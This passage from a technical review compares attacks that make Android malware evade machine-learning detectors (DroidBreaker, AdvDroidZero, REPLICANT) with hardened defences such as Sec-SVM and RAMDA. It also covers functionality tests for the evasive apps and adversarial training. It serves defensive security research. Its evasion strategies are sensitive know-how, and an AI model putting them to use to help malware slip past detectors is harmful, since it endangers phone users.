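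For comparison, they ran AdvDroidZero, a 2023 attack by He, Xia and colleagues. It adds manifest entries and code from benign apps and uses changes in the score to decide what to try next. The table shows attack success rates for 100 malware samples from each dataset, before any check that the apps still worked. The third detector uses APIGraph's features, which group similar API calls.

| Dataset | Detector | DroidBreaker, 10 queries | AdvDroidZero, 10 queries | AdvDroidZero, 40 queries |
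|---|---|---|---|---|
| APG | Drebin | 94% | 65% | 84% |
| APG | Sec-SVM | 96% | 76% | 89% |
| APG | APIGraph | 94% | 45% | 70% |
| ELSA | Drebin | 95% | 10% | 31% |
| ELSA | Sec-SVM | 95% | 15% | 33% |
| ELSA | APIGraph | 66% | 9% | 30% |

Sec-SVM, the hardened detector, was no harder to evade than Drebin in any column, though most of the differences between the two are small enough to be chance in a sample of 100. DroidBreaker had to change more features to evade Sec-SVM, but this took few extra queries because it could apply many edits to an app before submitting it again. Allowing more queries barely improved DroidBreaker's results against either detector.

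APIGraph did best, although it was not designed to resist attacks. On ELSA, DroidBreaker needed the full 40 queries to evade it 85% of the time. Adding or hiding a single call may have less effect on APIGraph because it records only groups of similar calls.

The choice of dataset affected AdvDroidZero's success rate far more than hardening did. After 40 queries, the attack's success rate against Drebin was 84% on APG and 31% on ELSA. Someone who tested Sec-SVM only with AdvDroidZero on ELSA would have seen it withstand two attacks in three and might have credited its weight cap, even though plain Drebin did just as well.

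### Attackers who see only the verdict

REPLICANT, the attack by McFadden and colleagues, works without the score and trains on a surrogate detector. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to learn which fragments of benign code to add to an app and when to submit the result. It receives a large reward for evading the surrogate and a small penalty for each addition and each failed attempt. It learns a general strategy that it can then apply to new malware and a different detector.

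The tests used Hypercube, with malware from the year after each detector's training data. In the matched setting, which is the most favourable to the attacker, the surrogate has the same design and feature set as the target but learned from different apps. McFadden and colleagues gave four other attackers the same limited information:

- The greedy attack follows Pierazzi and colleagues in choosing the fragments with the greatest expected effect on the score, estimated here from the surrogate.
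- AdvDroidZero used a reduced set of 662 edits, because it did worse with the full set.
- EvadeDroid, an attack by Bostani and Moonsamy, tries fragments at random and drops any that do not lower the detector's confidence.
- The random attacker chooses both the fragments and the moments to submit without any guidance.

AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid normally rely on the target's own score. In these re-runs they had to use the surrogate's score, so the conditions were harsher than those the two attacks were built for. The study calculated success rates from the recorded features of each fragment, without building the edited apps, and set limits on combinations that would conflict in a real app.

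| Detector | REPLICANT | Greedy | EvadeDroid | AdvDroidZero | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SVM | 99.1% | 99.1% | 84.0% | 73.5% | 74.2% |
| Sec-SVM | 98.2% | 98.7% | 73.5% | 53.6% | 54.3% |
| Random forest | 93.3% | 65.8% | 69.9% | 72.1% | 70.7% |
| DeepDrebin | 96.5% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 56.0% | 57.9% |
| RAMDA | 99.9% | 64.5% | 72.0% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| HCC | 98.7% | 96.1% | 85.2% | 79.2% | 81.6% |
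| DRMD | 90.2% | 25.2% | 34.0% | 14.5% | 16.8% |

DeepDrebin is Grosse and colleagues' neural network without adversarial training. HCC is a neural network that learns by comparing pairs of apps, and DRMD is a detector that McFadden and several co-authors had earlier trained by reinforcement learning. Only Sec-SVM and RAMDA were designed to resist evasion. Each figure is an average over three feature sets and ten repetitions with new random splits.

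The two strongest attacks evaded Sec-SVM about as often as the plain SVM. The differences of 0.9 and 0.4 percentage points are smaller than the variation between repetitions. Sec-SVM was more effective against the weaker attacks, reducing EvadeDroid's success rate by 10.5 points and AdvDroidZero's and the random attacker's by about 20 points each. These gaps are well outside the margins of error, and they persisted when McFadden and colleagues used stricter malware labels. Under those labels, the random attacker evaded the plain SVM 91.0% of the time and Sec-SVM 74.5% of the time, while REPLICANT and the greedy attack evaded both detectors every time.

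AdvDroidZero did no better against Sec-SVM than random choice, so it was effectively guessing. As expected, the weight cap makes guessing less effective. In the plain SVM, a few features have very negative weights, and a random fragment containing one of them can be enough to evade detection. Sec-SVM has no such features, so an attacker who guesses has to accumulate many small gains within 20 queries. The greedy attacker doesn't have to guess, because a surrogate of the same type as the target has similar weights and shows which fragments are worth adding. REPLICANT learns which fragments to add through practice.

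This result seems to conflict with the re-run by Scano and colleagues, in which AdvDroidZero evaded Sec-SVM slightly more often than Drebin. The difference may come from the feedback the attacker gets. If the detector returns its score, the attacker can see which edits help and keep them, even if each helps only a little. If it returns only a verdict, the attacker learns nothing until the detector labels the app benign, so needing more edits makes the attack harder. The two studies also differ in their datasets, feature sets and implementations of Sec-SVM, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

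### RAMDA and misleadingly weak attacks

Attack success rates against RAMDA in the matched setting range from 64.5% for the greedy attack to 99.9% for REPLICANT. Testing only with the greedy attack, the strongest of the older Android attacks in McFadden and colleagues' comparison, would make RAMDA look much more robust than either SVM. But the random attacker evaded it 82.6% of the time. The greedy attack ranks its options and the random attacker doesn't, so the greedy attack's lower success rate shows that its ranking is misleading and reflects the attack's weakness more than RAMDA's robustness.

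RAMDA's design may explain this. Its second check looks for unusual combinations of features, so a fragment that seems helpful on its own may not help when combined with others. The greedy attack also had to approximate each fragment's effect on the neural networks, whereas for linear models it could read the effect directly from the weights. The random forest, which has no protection against evasion, withstood the greedy attack almost exactly as often as RAMDA did. Both are difficult for an attack that adds up separate contributions, but neither withstood one that learned from complete sequences of edits.

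The same caution applies to the white-box success rate of 64.4% against RAMDA in *More Is Never Less*, since full knowledge of a detector helps little if the attack's search uses it poorly. REPLICANT did much better with only a surrogate and the target's verdicts, although the two studies used different test conditions, so the figures are not directly comparable.

McFadden and colleagues also tested RAMDA's set of 379 features with all seven detectors. In the matched setting, REPLICANT's average success rate was 92.5% on this set, compared with 98.8% on Drebin's features and 98.3% on APIGraph's. Restricting the detectors to RAMDA's features made evasion slightly harder, but they were still easy to evade.

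The feature set appeared to offer more protection when the attacker had practised on a different one. When the surrogate and target differed only in their feature sets, REPLICANT's average success rate fell from 96.6% to 78.8%, with the lowest success rates in pairs that included RAMDA's features. McFadden and colleagues don't attribute this to intrinsic robustness in RAMDA. Many of the changes an attacker learns to make on a large feature set have no effect on a detector that records only RAMDA's 379 features. If the attacker practises on those 379 features instead and the target uses a larger set, the attacker has learned to influence only a small part of the new detector's input. The mismatch is the obstacle in both cases, and an attacker who practised on RAMDA's own features could evade a RAMDA target with little difficulty.

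Their reasoning is sound for an attacker who knows which features the detector uses. The mismatch does make the attack harder for one who doesn't, so a defender could benefit from keeping the feature set private. But this protection comes from secrecy, so any unusual feature set would provide it, and it would end when the attacker found out which features were used.

### Which attackers the extra effort still stops

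Sec-SVM retained some robustness against attackers who had poor guidance and little feedback, but almost none against attackers who knew its weights, could see its score or had trained a good surrogate. Demontis and colleagues acknowledged much of this in 2017, but they did not anticipate how easy the extra changes would become. The evidence for RAMDA's robustness is weaker still, since even an attacker choosing changes at random evaded it four times in five.

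These tests compare attackers as well as detectors, and other limits on the attacker had effects at least as large as those of the hardened designs. In an additional test on Drebin's features, McFadden and colleagues restricted REPLICANT to the 662 edits that AdvDroidZero used, and its average success rate fell from 95.5% to 76.6%. A detector may therefore seem robust only because the attack used to test it left out edits that would have worked.

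Attackers also succeed more often when they can make repeated attempts. McFadden and colleagues compared REPLICANT with a version that prepares each app against the surrogate and submits it to the target only once. Allowing only one submission reduced the success rate from 96.6% to 59.4% in the matched setting, and from 78.8% to 43.3% across all 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target, which included different designs, feature sets and training years. REPLICANT overtook the single-submission version within three queries on average. An attacker who can test an app privately against the detector, for instance because the detector runs on a phone, is therefore much more dangerous than one who gets a single submission to an app store. Limiting submissions would protect against a capable attacker better than Sec-SVM's cap does, but only if the defender can recognise that the submissions come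 from the same person.

Using several different detectors may also help. Scano and colleagues ran DroidBreaker against the roughly 70 scanners on VirusTotal, allowing it ten queries per app to reduce the number of alarms. On average, 27% of the scanners flagged the original malware and 13% flagged the edited versions. Signing the apps again with a new certificate, which changes no code, was enough to lower the figure to 22%. A majority of the edited apps got past some well-known products, but on average about nine scanners still flagged each one. Evading every member of a varied group is much harder than evading one known linear model, even though a change of certificate can fool some of the products on VirusTotal.

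None of these three studies attacked the deep ensembles of Li and Li or PAD, and their results for Sec-SVM do not carry over to those designs. They also did not test a monotone detector, which is guaranteed to withstand added fragments. That guarantee does not rule out an attack that Pierazzi and colleagues raise as a possibility, in which the attacker moves a small malicious part into a benign app instead of adding benign code to malware. The score could not fall below that of the benign app, but it might stay under the threshold if the malicious part has few suspicious features. They left this for future work because it would require a dataset that marks exactly which lines of each app are malicious.

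## Do the evasive apps still work?

Most attack success rates count the apps that a detector labelled benign, whether or not those apps still ran. But an app that crashes on the victim's phone is useless to the attacker. Berger, Hajaj and Dvir (2020), in *When the Guard failed the Droid*, made this point early. They altered malware to get past several detectors, some of which then caught none of it, and then checked whether the altered apps still worked. Some of the apps that evaded detection failed even a simple test of whether they worked.

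Few other researchers checked whether their evasive apps still worked. In their 2022 survey, Berger and colleagues found no functionality test for most of the attacks they listed. For the 2020 attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, they recorded only that the apps were installed and launched. The survey lists the 2017 attack by Yang and colleagues as untested, but Pierazzi and colleagues write that Yang's team installed and ran each app. Berger and colleagues call for a standard test but doubt that researchers will ever agree on how many apps to check.

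### What each check can miss

| Check | What a pass means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilds | The editing tools produced a complete app file | Android may refuse to install it |
| Installs | Android accepted the file | The app may crash as soon as it starts |
| Launches | The app started and stayed open | Damage to screens or background services that the test never reached |
| Logs no crash | Android recorded no fatal error during the run | The malicious part may silently do nothing |
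| Makes the same monitored calls | Every monitored API call seen in the original also occurred in the attacked version | Unmonitored calls, calls with the wrong data, and behaviour that the run did not trigger |

Suppose an attack on the made-up SMS malware breaks the link to its background service. The app still installs, its screens open and the log shows no error, but it never calls sendTextMessage(), which only the last check would reveal. If the malware sends messages only after the phone restarts, a short run would not trigger the call in either the original or the modified app, so the broken app would pass every check.

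Pierazzi and colleagues allowed for strict tests, such as requiring identical call traces. For their own attack, though, they relied mainly on the argument that it removes nothing from the malware and that the code it adds sits behind conditions that are always false. They acknowledged that starting each app on an emulator could not explore every path through it.

Their argument is about what the added code does at runtime. It doesn't show that Android will accept an app containing that code, because Android checks code when loading it, even code that would never run.

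### Paired runs on a phone

Scano and colleagues built a stricter test to evaluate DroidBreaker and its rivals. They ran each original app and its attacked version on a OnePlus 6 phone with Android 11, allowing four minutes per pair. They used a physical phone because much modern malware detects emulators and some apps lack the libraries to run on them. One program worked through each app's screens in a consistent order, while another recorded calls to sensitive parts of Android, such as storage and networking.

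An attacked app passed if it met three conditions:

- The log showed no fatal error.
- The log showed no sign that API calls added by the attack had run.
- Every monitored call made by the original also appeared in the attacked version.

These runs are slow, so Scano and colleagues checked installation on up to 100 apps per attack and used samples of 50 for the later checks.

| Attack | Installed | No crash logged | Same monitored calls |
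|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 attack, as released | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 2020 attack, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| 2020 attack, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Li and Li's released apps | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

As released, the 2020 attack built only four apps, and none of them ran. After one repair, every app built and installed, but Android rejected some of the added material and none of the 50 apps in the sample ran. A study that checked only installation would have counted all of them as working. A second repair stopped the crashes, and 32 of 50 apps then passed the full check.

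That last figure is uncertain because the paper's table gives 32 and its text gives 38, so the functional rate is either 64% or 76%. The sample of 50 is also small. If 32 is correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 76%. DroidBreaker clearly broke fewer apps if the table is right, but its advantage is much less certain if the text is right.

Li and Li's software failed to build any of the malware that Scano and colleagues had selected, so the test used 50 attacked apps that Li and Li had released. These came from different malware, so the results are less directly comparable with the other rows. Thirty of the apps crashed, either because they referred to components that no longer existed under the expected name or because Android could not accept the added content. Another 12 ran but did not make all the calls that the original app made. If the 800 apps that Li and Li submitted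 to VirusTotal broke at the same rate, about 130 would still have worked.

AdvDroidZero's failures came from missing classes, forbidden access to other parts of the app, and added code that interfered with the original components.

Before it starts the attack, DroidBreaker discards edits that prevent an app from building, which helps explain its perfect installation rate. Scano and colleagues attribute its four later failures to tools. Two apps had protection against repackaging and broke even when the researchers rebuilt them unchanged, so they would still be failures for an attacker. The other two may have worked, but the recording software could not reconstruct their calls. Scano and colleagues do not report checking whether the same problems caused the other attacks' failures, but even four extra passes would leave AdvDroidZero at 32 of 50.

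The full check can also fail a working app because a harmless call did not happen during the second run, or pass a broken one because the original made few monitored calls, leaving little for the attacked version to reproduce. Malware that becomes inactive when it detects the recording software would be an example of the second problem. Scano and colleagues do not report how many calls the originals made.

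They also do not report comparing each original with a second run of itself, which would have shown how often the test fails an unchanged app. This baseline matters because, in the experiments on PAD, only 80 of 100 Drebin apps passed a test with random input before being attacked. DroidBreaker's own results are a rough substitute for this baseline. If chance differences between runs caused many failures, DroidBreaker's apps should have failed more often too, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the failures of AdvDroidZero or the repaired 2020 attack.

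### Old tools or a broken attack?

Pierazzi and colleagues reported that the apps from their 2020 attack installed and started, while Scano and colleagues could not get any to run without repairs. Both reports may be accurate, because the attack depends on several pieces of software, and Scano and colleagues found that its stability varied with the combination of versions. They contacted Pierazzi and colleagues and tried several settings, but still needed the repairs. They also cite a 2023 reproducibility study by Olszewski and colleagues, which found that missing documentation and configuration details made the attack hard to reproduce.

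The version of Android may also matter. Pierazzi and colleagues published their attack before Android 11 came out, so their emulator must have run an earlier version, which may have accepted apps that Android 11 rejects. Scano and colleagues do not report testing the apps on an older version. Their results show that the released software does not work in a recent setting, but they do not show that the 2020 apps were broken originally.

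Old tools explain less convincingly why some apps ran after both repairs but no longer made all the original's calls. Scano and colleagues suggest that the conditions guarding the added code still affect how the app runs, which would contradict the claim that the attack preserves behaviour by construction. But they do not identify the missing calls, so it is unclear how many of these apps lost their malicious behaviour and how many lost something trivial.

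Pierazzi and Cavallaro, two of the four people who developed the 2020 attack, also co-wrote the REPLICANT study, which appeared two months after DroidBreaker. In it, McFadden and colleagues cite DroidBreaker as work on new capability sets but do not respond to its functionality results. They repeat the original argument that transplanting code preserves the malware's behaviour because it only adds material. This does little to answer DroidBreaker's results, though two months may have been too short to prepare a response.

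Scano and colleagues, who wrote DroidBreaker, also have a stake in the outcome, since four of them (Maiorca, Giacinto, Roli and Biggio) helped create Sec-SVM, which the 2020 attack had defeated. They also designed the test in which their attack did best. But the results do little to improve Sec-SVM's reputation, because DroidBreaker evades it too and most of the resulting apps still work. The team has released the code for the attack and the functionality test, so other researchers can check the comparison.

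### What broken apps do to the success rates

After 40 queries, AdvDroidZero evaded Sec-SVM with 89% of the APG samples. Multiplying this by its functional rate of 28/50 gives 50% that evaded detection and still worked. Scano and colleagues give 51%, apparently because they used a slightly higher functional rate before rounding.

| Attack on Sec-SVM | Evaded | Evaded and still worked |
|---|---|---|
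| DroidBreaker, APG, 40 queries | 96% | 88% |
| AdvDroidZero, APG, 40 queries | 89% | 51% |
| DroidBreaker, ELSA, 40 queries | 95% | 87% |
| AdvDroidZero, ELSA, 40 queries | 33% | 19% |
| Repaired 2020 attack, APG, white-box | 100% | 64% (76% if 38 apps passed) |

The first four rows are estimates by Scano and colleagues, and the last row applies the same multiplication to the repaired attack. It assumes that the apps still evaded Sec-SVM after the second repair, but the paper gives no separate success rate for that stage. The second repair changed the apps' contents, so their scores may have changed too.

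Even the corrected figure for AdvDroidZero may be too high. A third of its apps failed the installation check, but 42 of the 50 in the later sample ran without a crash. A random sample of all 100 would be very unlikely to include so many installable apps, so the 50 probably came from the apps that had installed. If the 89% includes apps that could not be installed, the share that evaded Sec-SVM and worked would be about 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.56, or 33%.

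A more serious limitation for comparing detectors is that the calculation uses one average functional rate per attack. It lowers AdvDroidZero's success from 84% to 48% against Drebin and from 89% to 51% against Sec-SVM, so the ratio between the two barely changes. But if extra changes tend to damage apps, as Demontis and colleagues expected, apps edited to evade Sec-SVM should work less often than those edited to evade Drebin, and a shared average would not show that difference.

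Suppose each inserted fragment has a 2% chance of breaking the app, independently of the others. About 90% of apps would still work after five fragments, and about 67% after 20. A detector that forced the attacker to insert 20 fragments instead of five would stop a substantial share of attacks without catching any more apps. In the 2020 experiment, tool errors were almost twice as frequent against Sec-SVM, which suggests that something like this can happen. DroidBreaker's small edits seem much less likely to cause it, since most of its apps worked in samples that covered several detectors. Testing the idea properly would require separate rates of working apps for Drebin and Sec-SVM, which Scano and colleagues do not give.

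### Effects computed in advance

The share of attacked apps that still work is not available for REPLICANT, because McFadden and colleagues calculated its results without building the apps. They took code fragments from earlier transplantation attacks and computed which features each one adds, which gave the attacker 3,143 fragments that affect Drebin's features. When the attacker picks a fragment, the program switches on the corresponding features and runs the detector on the new feature vector.

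The method makes very large comparisons possible. The study contains 379,680 attack evaluations, and running a four-minute test for each on one phone would take almost three years. McFadden and colleagues argue that the attacks remain realizable because every step corresponds to a real edit with a known effect. When combining fragments, they exclude any fragment whose classes conflict with those of an earlier one, or that has more than three permissions or 60 classes.

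These rules prevent some conflicts, but they can't show that the finished app will install and run, or that its features will match the calculated ones. Pierazzi and colleagues estimated the side effects of their fragments by inserting each into a minimal test app. In the repaired attack, these predictions missed on average at least half of the features that changed in the finished apps. McFadden and colleagues computed the effects of their fragments themselves, so their error may be smaller, but nobody has measured it.

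The fragment in the earlier example lowers an app's score from 4 to −0.5. If it also brings in two unrecorded features with weights of +0.5 each, the true score is 0.5 and the detector catches the app. If their weights are −0.5 each, the true score is −1.5 and the app evades detection by a wider margin than predicted. REPLICANT's attack stops as soon as the detector labels the app benign, so some of its successes may be so close to the decision boundary that a small error would reverse them.

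A real attacker would have some protection against such errors, because the detector would classify the finished app, including every side effect, and the attacker could keep editing and resubmitting an app that was still flagged. Unrecorded features might therefore make REPLICANT need extra queries more often than they made it fail. Its strategy could suffer more if the recorded effects it learned from were often wrong, although an attacker could correct them by building apps and testing them against the surrogate.

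Broken apps would be harder to correct for. If REPLICANT's apps worked as often as those of the repaired 2020 attack, its 98.2% success rate against Sec-SVM in the matched setting would fall to about 63%. If they worked only as often as AdvDroidZero's, it would fall to 55%. These figures are only illustrations, because the share of apps that still work depends on the software that inserts the fragments and on how many fragments each app receives. The study's ranking of attacks is probably more reliable than its absolute rates, since nearly all the attacks drew on the same fragments, but an attack that needed more fragments could still break more apps. *More Is Never Less* also relied on recorded effects, so the same caution applies to its success rates for detectors without a monotone guarantee.

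### How far the older results overstated the threat

Scano and colleagues conclude that earlier studies systematically overestimated attack success, and their measurements support this for the three older attacks they tested. Between a quarter and five sixths of the apps in the final samples failed the full check, even after two repairs in one case. The original success rates were therefore much higher than the share of malware that would evade a detector and still do damage.

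Apps that crashed after evading Sec-SVM were harmless because the attacker's software had failed, and better software can fix that. The crashes therefore don't show that the hardened detectors were robust. Small repairs to the 2020 attack raised its functional rate from zero to at least 64%. DroidBreaker then evaded Sec-SVM with an estimated 88% of the APG samples in working order. The 2026 experiment is the best evidence that attackers can defeat Sec-SVM in practice, and the 2020 attack provides weaker support.

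Attackers can also catch broken apps before release, which these calculations don't account for. They can run each edited app on their own phones, without querying the detector, and discard or rework any that fail. A functional rate of 56% would be a serious obstacle for someone who needed one particular sample to work on the first attempt, but much less of one for someone who could make several versions and release whichever worked.

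## Must the training attacks be real apps?

Adversarial training prepares a detector only for attacks like those in its training data. Li and Li trained their ensemble on edited feature vectors, and PAD was trained the same way. One view is that this is enough because edited vectors include everything a real attacker can produce. The opposing view is that most of those vectors don't correspond to any possible app, so training on them wastes effort and can miss what real edits do.

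Building a finished app for every training sample would take too long. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) report that one feature-space attack takes 0.002 to 0.09 seconds, while a realizable attack takes more than 200 seconds. For 10,000 samples, that is at most 15 minutes compared with more than three weeks. They therefore recorded in advance which features each edit adds and had the training program combine the recorded effects. McFadden and colleagues did the same. This takes about a second per sample, but training a neural network on the greedy attack of 2020 can still take around 15 hours for one pass through the data.

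In these Android experiments, "realizable" training means training on feature combinations that real edits to an app should produce. Some of the corresponding apps might crash, but that matters less in training than in a test of an attack, because a working app could have nearly the same feature vector.

### What each kind of training attack offers

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a detector which withstands every permitted change to an app's feature vector also withstands real edits to the app that keep the vector within the same limits. The argument for feature-space training rests on this proof, because it means the defender doesn't need to know which code attackers will transplant or which tool they will use.

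However, this works only if the training program finds the worst changes, and PAD's weakness against mimicry suggests that gradient searches often miss them. A program that can try only some of the possible changes has to choose which ones to try.

Training on impossible samples can also make a detector flag harmless apps. Suppose a linear detector flags any app that scores 0 or higher, and it gives a malware sample +4. The simulated attacker may add 100 features and picks ones that each weigh −0.1, which lowers the score to −6. If the other weights don't change, training has to raise these 100 weights to an average of −0.04 before the detector catches the altered sample. Perhaps no app could combine all 100 features, but many harmless apps have ten of them. Those ten used to lower an app's score by 1.0 and now lower it by only 0.4, so the detector will flag some of these apps.

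A neural network can avoid this problem by learning not to rely on the strange combination while still relying on a few of the features in an ordinary app. But learning this uses some of its capacity, which is wasted if no attacker can produce the combination.

The other objection is that attacks found by gradient search lack side effects. The search adds only features that help the app evade detection, whereas a transplanted code fragment might bring twelve such features and three that make the app look malicious. A detector could use those three to recognise the attack, but it is unlikely to learn this from samples that contain only the twelve.

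Pierazzi and colleagues suggested that modelling what attackers can do to real apps would narrow the changes a defender has to consider, which might lead to more robust detectors. The study's expanded version, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025), adds an evaluation of adversarial training on the models it attacks, under several scenarios. The learned domain constraints of Bostani, Zhao and colleagues are a compromise, because they keep the speed of feature-space attacks but rule out many impossible vectors.

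### Conflicting results outside Android

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues compared training on unrealistic and realistic examples in text classification, botnet detection and malware detection. Unrealistic examples protected models as well as realistic ones in some domains but helped only a little in others, including malware detection. According to Bostani and colleagues, malware detectors trained on unrealizable samples resisted realistic attacks less well than those trained on realizable ones.

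In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) studied detectors that read a program's raw bytes. They made several attacks that produce working programs fast enough to use in training. Unlike Dyrmishi and colleagues, they found that training on unrealistic attacks could also make a detector reasonably robust, but its ordinary accuracy fell considerably.

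These results may not apply to Android, because changing bytes in a program file is unlike adding strings to a Drebin vector, and most studies of this kind harden a single type of model. Bostani and colleagues also object that Dyrmishi and colleagues did not test their hardened malware detectors against attackers with full knowledge. The conflict still suggests that the effect of realism depends on the features and the model, which Bostani and colleagues set out to test.

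### The same detectors trained both ways

Bostani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, which took over six months. The models were linear SVMs, decision trees and neural networks, each using either Drebin's features or RAMDA's 379 features. The researchers varied how many changes the simulated attacker could make and what share of the malware it altered. Because realizable attacks are slow, the researchers compared them with feature-space attacks on only one dataset, the apps from 2017 and 2018 that Pierazzi and colleagues collected.

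Four attacks supplied the training samples:

- JSMA, a feature-space attack, changes one feature at a time, as Grosse and colleagues' attack did. Its samples tend to end up only slightly on the benign side of the boundary.
- PGD (projected gradient descent), also a feature-space attack, takes many steps in the direction that raises the loss. Its samples usually end up further past the boundary.
- The greedy attack of 2020 and EvadeDroid are realizable and transplant code from benign apps.

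To test the hardened models, Bostani and colleagues attacked 1,000 detected malware samples with the greedy attack and with EvadeDroid. They then calculated how much more of the attacked malware a hardened model caught than an ordinarily trained one. Without this comparison, hardening would look more effective than it was when a model was already hard to evade.

The table gives the gains in percentage points, with the greedy attack before each slash and EvadeDroid after it. All the training and test attacks in a row had the same limit on the number of changed features. The limit differs between rows, so the JSMA and PGD results also differ.

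| Features and model | Realizable attack in training | Gain from realizable training | Gain from JSMA | Gain from PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, neural network | Greedy | 63.6 / 0.3 | 59.3 / 48.4 | 32.6 / 27.6 |
| Drebin, neural network | EvadeDroid | 0.0 / 17.7 | 36.3 / 50.9 | 26.4 / 29.6 |
| Drebin, linear SVM | Greedy | 9.7 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 46.1 / 49.0 |
| Drebin, linear SVM | EvadeDroid | 0.5 / 6.5 | 0.4 / 2.0 | 47.3 / 52.6 |
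| RAMDA, neural network | Greedy | 63.2 / 31.0 | 47.8 / 61.0 | 45.7 / 57.6 |
| RAMDA, neural network | EvadeDroid | 86.0 / 84.8 | 51.2 / 65.4 | 47.4 / 59.4 |
| RAMDA, linear SVM | Greedy | 35.1 / 19.6 | 35.4 / 73.7 | 74.9 / 71.2 |
| RAMDA, linear SVM | EvadeDroid | 31.7 / 23.3 | 59.4 / 72.5 | 65.4 / 76.7 |

On Drebin's features, training on attacks that produce working apps protected the neural network only against the attack used in training, if at all. Training on the greedy attack raised the network's detection rate by 63.6 percentage points on malware altered by that attack, but by only 0.3 points on malware altered by EvadeDroid. Training on JSMA helped almost as much against the greedy attack and far more against EvadeDroid, although JSMA's samples might not correspond to any app.

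The results differed on RAMDA's features, where training the network on EvadeDroid produced the largest gains in the whole comparison, about equally large against both attacks. The linear SVM, however, still gained more from training on PGD than on either realizable attack. The feature set also mattered for decision trees, which never gained more than about six points from realizable training on Drebin's features. On RAMDA's features, they gained about 62 points against the greedy attack from training on either EvadeDroid or PGD.

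So training on samples that real edits could produce is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. To explain this, Bostani and colleagues counted how often each feature changed during training and during the later attack. On RAMDA's features, they found a large overlap for networks trained on either EvadeDroid or JSMA. Two attacks that can change only 379 features are likely to change many of the same ones, but with 10,000 features they can change almost entirely different sets, so training on one attack does little to prepare the detector for the other.

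The example of the 100 additions helps explain the SVM's results. Training with PGD forces a linear model to put much less weight on benign features, which protects it against any attack that adds them. This makes the model more like a monotone detector, with a similar loss in performance. The SVM's F1 on Drebin's features fell from 86.1% to 72.6% in the row with the greedy attack. The neural network's F1 did not fall, and realizable training reduced F1 very little for either model. These results support the claim that impossible samples harm a model too simple to treat them as exceptions.

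Making the feature-space samples more extreme did not reliably help. On the apps from 2017 and 2018, JSMA training beat PGD training in half of 240 comparisons across different limits, features, models and test attacks. JSMA was usually better for neural networks and PGD for linear SVMs, at least on Drebin's features. Neural networks often became more robust when attacked samples made up a larger share of the malware in each training pass. This contradicts Dyrmishi and colleagues and Lucas and colleagues, who saw little benefit from adding more samples.

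Small differences in the table are not very reliable. In one series of decision trees trained with PGD, robust accuracy against the greedy attack was 58.1% with a limit of 50 changes, 18.8% with 55 and 49.2% with 60. A real effect of five extra changes is unlikely to reverse like that. Bostani and colleagues argue that repeating every experiment is impractical in a study this large, so chance may have shifted individual results considerably. The test attackers also kept to the same limit as the training attack, which a real attacker has no reason to do.

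### Fifteen rounds of attack and retraining

McFadden and colleagues compared two realizable attacks to see whether training on one improves a detector more than training on the other. They trained no detector on freely edited feature vectors, so their experiment cannot show whether training attacks must be realizable.

The two training attacks were REPLICANT and the greedy attack. Both had white-box access, since defenders can inspect their own detectors, and both chose from the same code fragments. This version of REPLICANT received the detector's score after every addition and a reward proportional to the drop in score, so it no longer had to learn when to submit an app.

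The procedure extends one from *How to train your antivirus* (Cortellazzi, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2024), which hardened part of a commercial antivirus system that analyses reports of how programs behave. Each round of REPLICANT training has four steps:

1. Train a new REPLICANT attacker from scratch against the current detector.
2. Save every altered sample that evades the detector at any point in the attacker's training.
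3. Remove duplicates and add the rest to the detector's training data, labelled as malware.
4. Retrain the detector and start the next round.

When the amount of attacker training stayed fixed, the number of new samples collapsed after five rounds because the detector had become harder to evade. McFadden and colleagues therefore doubled the attacker's training every five rounds. The greedy attack has no training phase, so they collected its samples as it altered one piece of malware after another.

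They hardened seven detectors in both ways, using Drebin's features, and then ran both attacks against each hardened detector. The test malware came from the two years after the detector's training data. Before hardening, the white-box REPLICANT attack evaded these detectors almost every time. The table shows attack success rates after 15 rounds, averaged over ten repetitions and two training years.

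| Detector | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by greedy | Trained on greedy, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on greedy, attacked by greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SVM | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Sec-SVM | 8.9% | 9.3% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| RAMDA | 16.0% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 19.6% |
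| HCC | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
| DRMD | 7.6% | 8.8% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
| Mean | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |

On average, REPLICANT training worked better than greedy training against both attacks, even though the REPLICANT-trained detectors had not been trained on the greedy attack. An attacker who tries both attacks on each detector and keeps the better one would get at least 16.6% of the malware past the detector on average after REPLICANT training, and at least 65.7% after greedy training.

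The detectors differed widely, which the averages don't show. The plain SVM gained nothing from greedy training and remained defenceless even against the greedy attack. Sec-SVM did better, with both attacks succeeding about half the time. The random forest, RAMDA and DRMD became resistant to the greedy attack but not to REPLICANT, which still evaded them 77% to 87% of the time. Testing those three only with the attack used to train them would have made them look well protected. Some of DRMD's apparent protection may not come from training, since the greedy attack succeeded only 25.2% of the time against the unhardened version in the black-box tests.

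Greedy training helped DeepDrebin and HCC much more. Afterwards, REPLICANT evaded DeepDrebin only 12.1% of the time and HCC only 25.7%. Both detectors did slightly better against the greedy attack after greedy training than after REPLICANT training, but the differences were within the margins of error.

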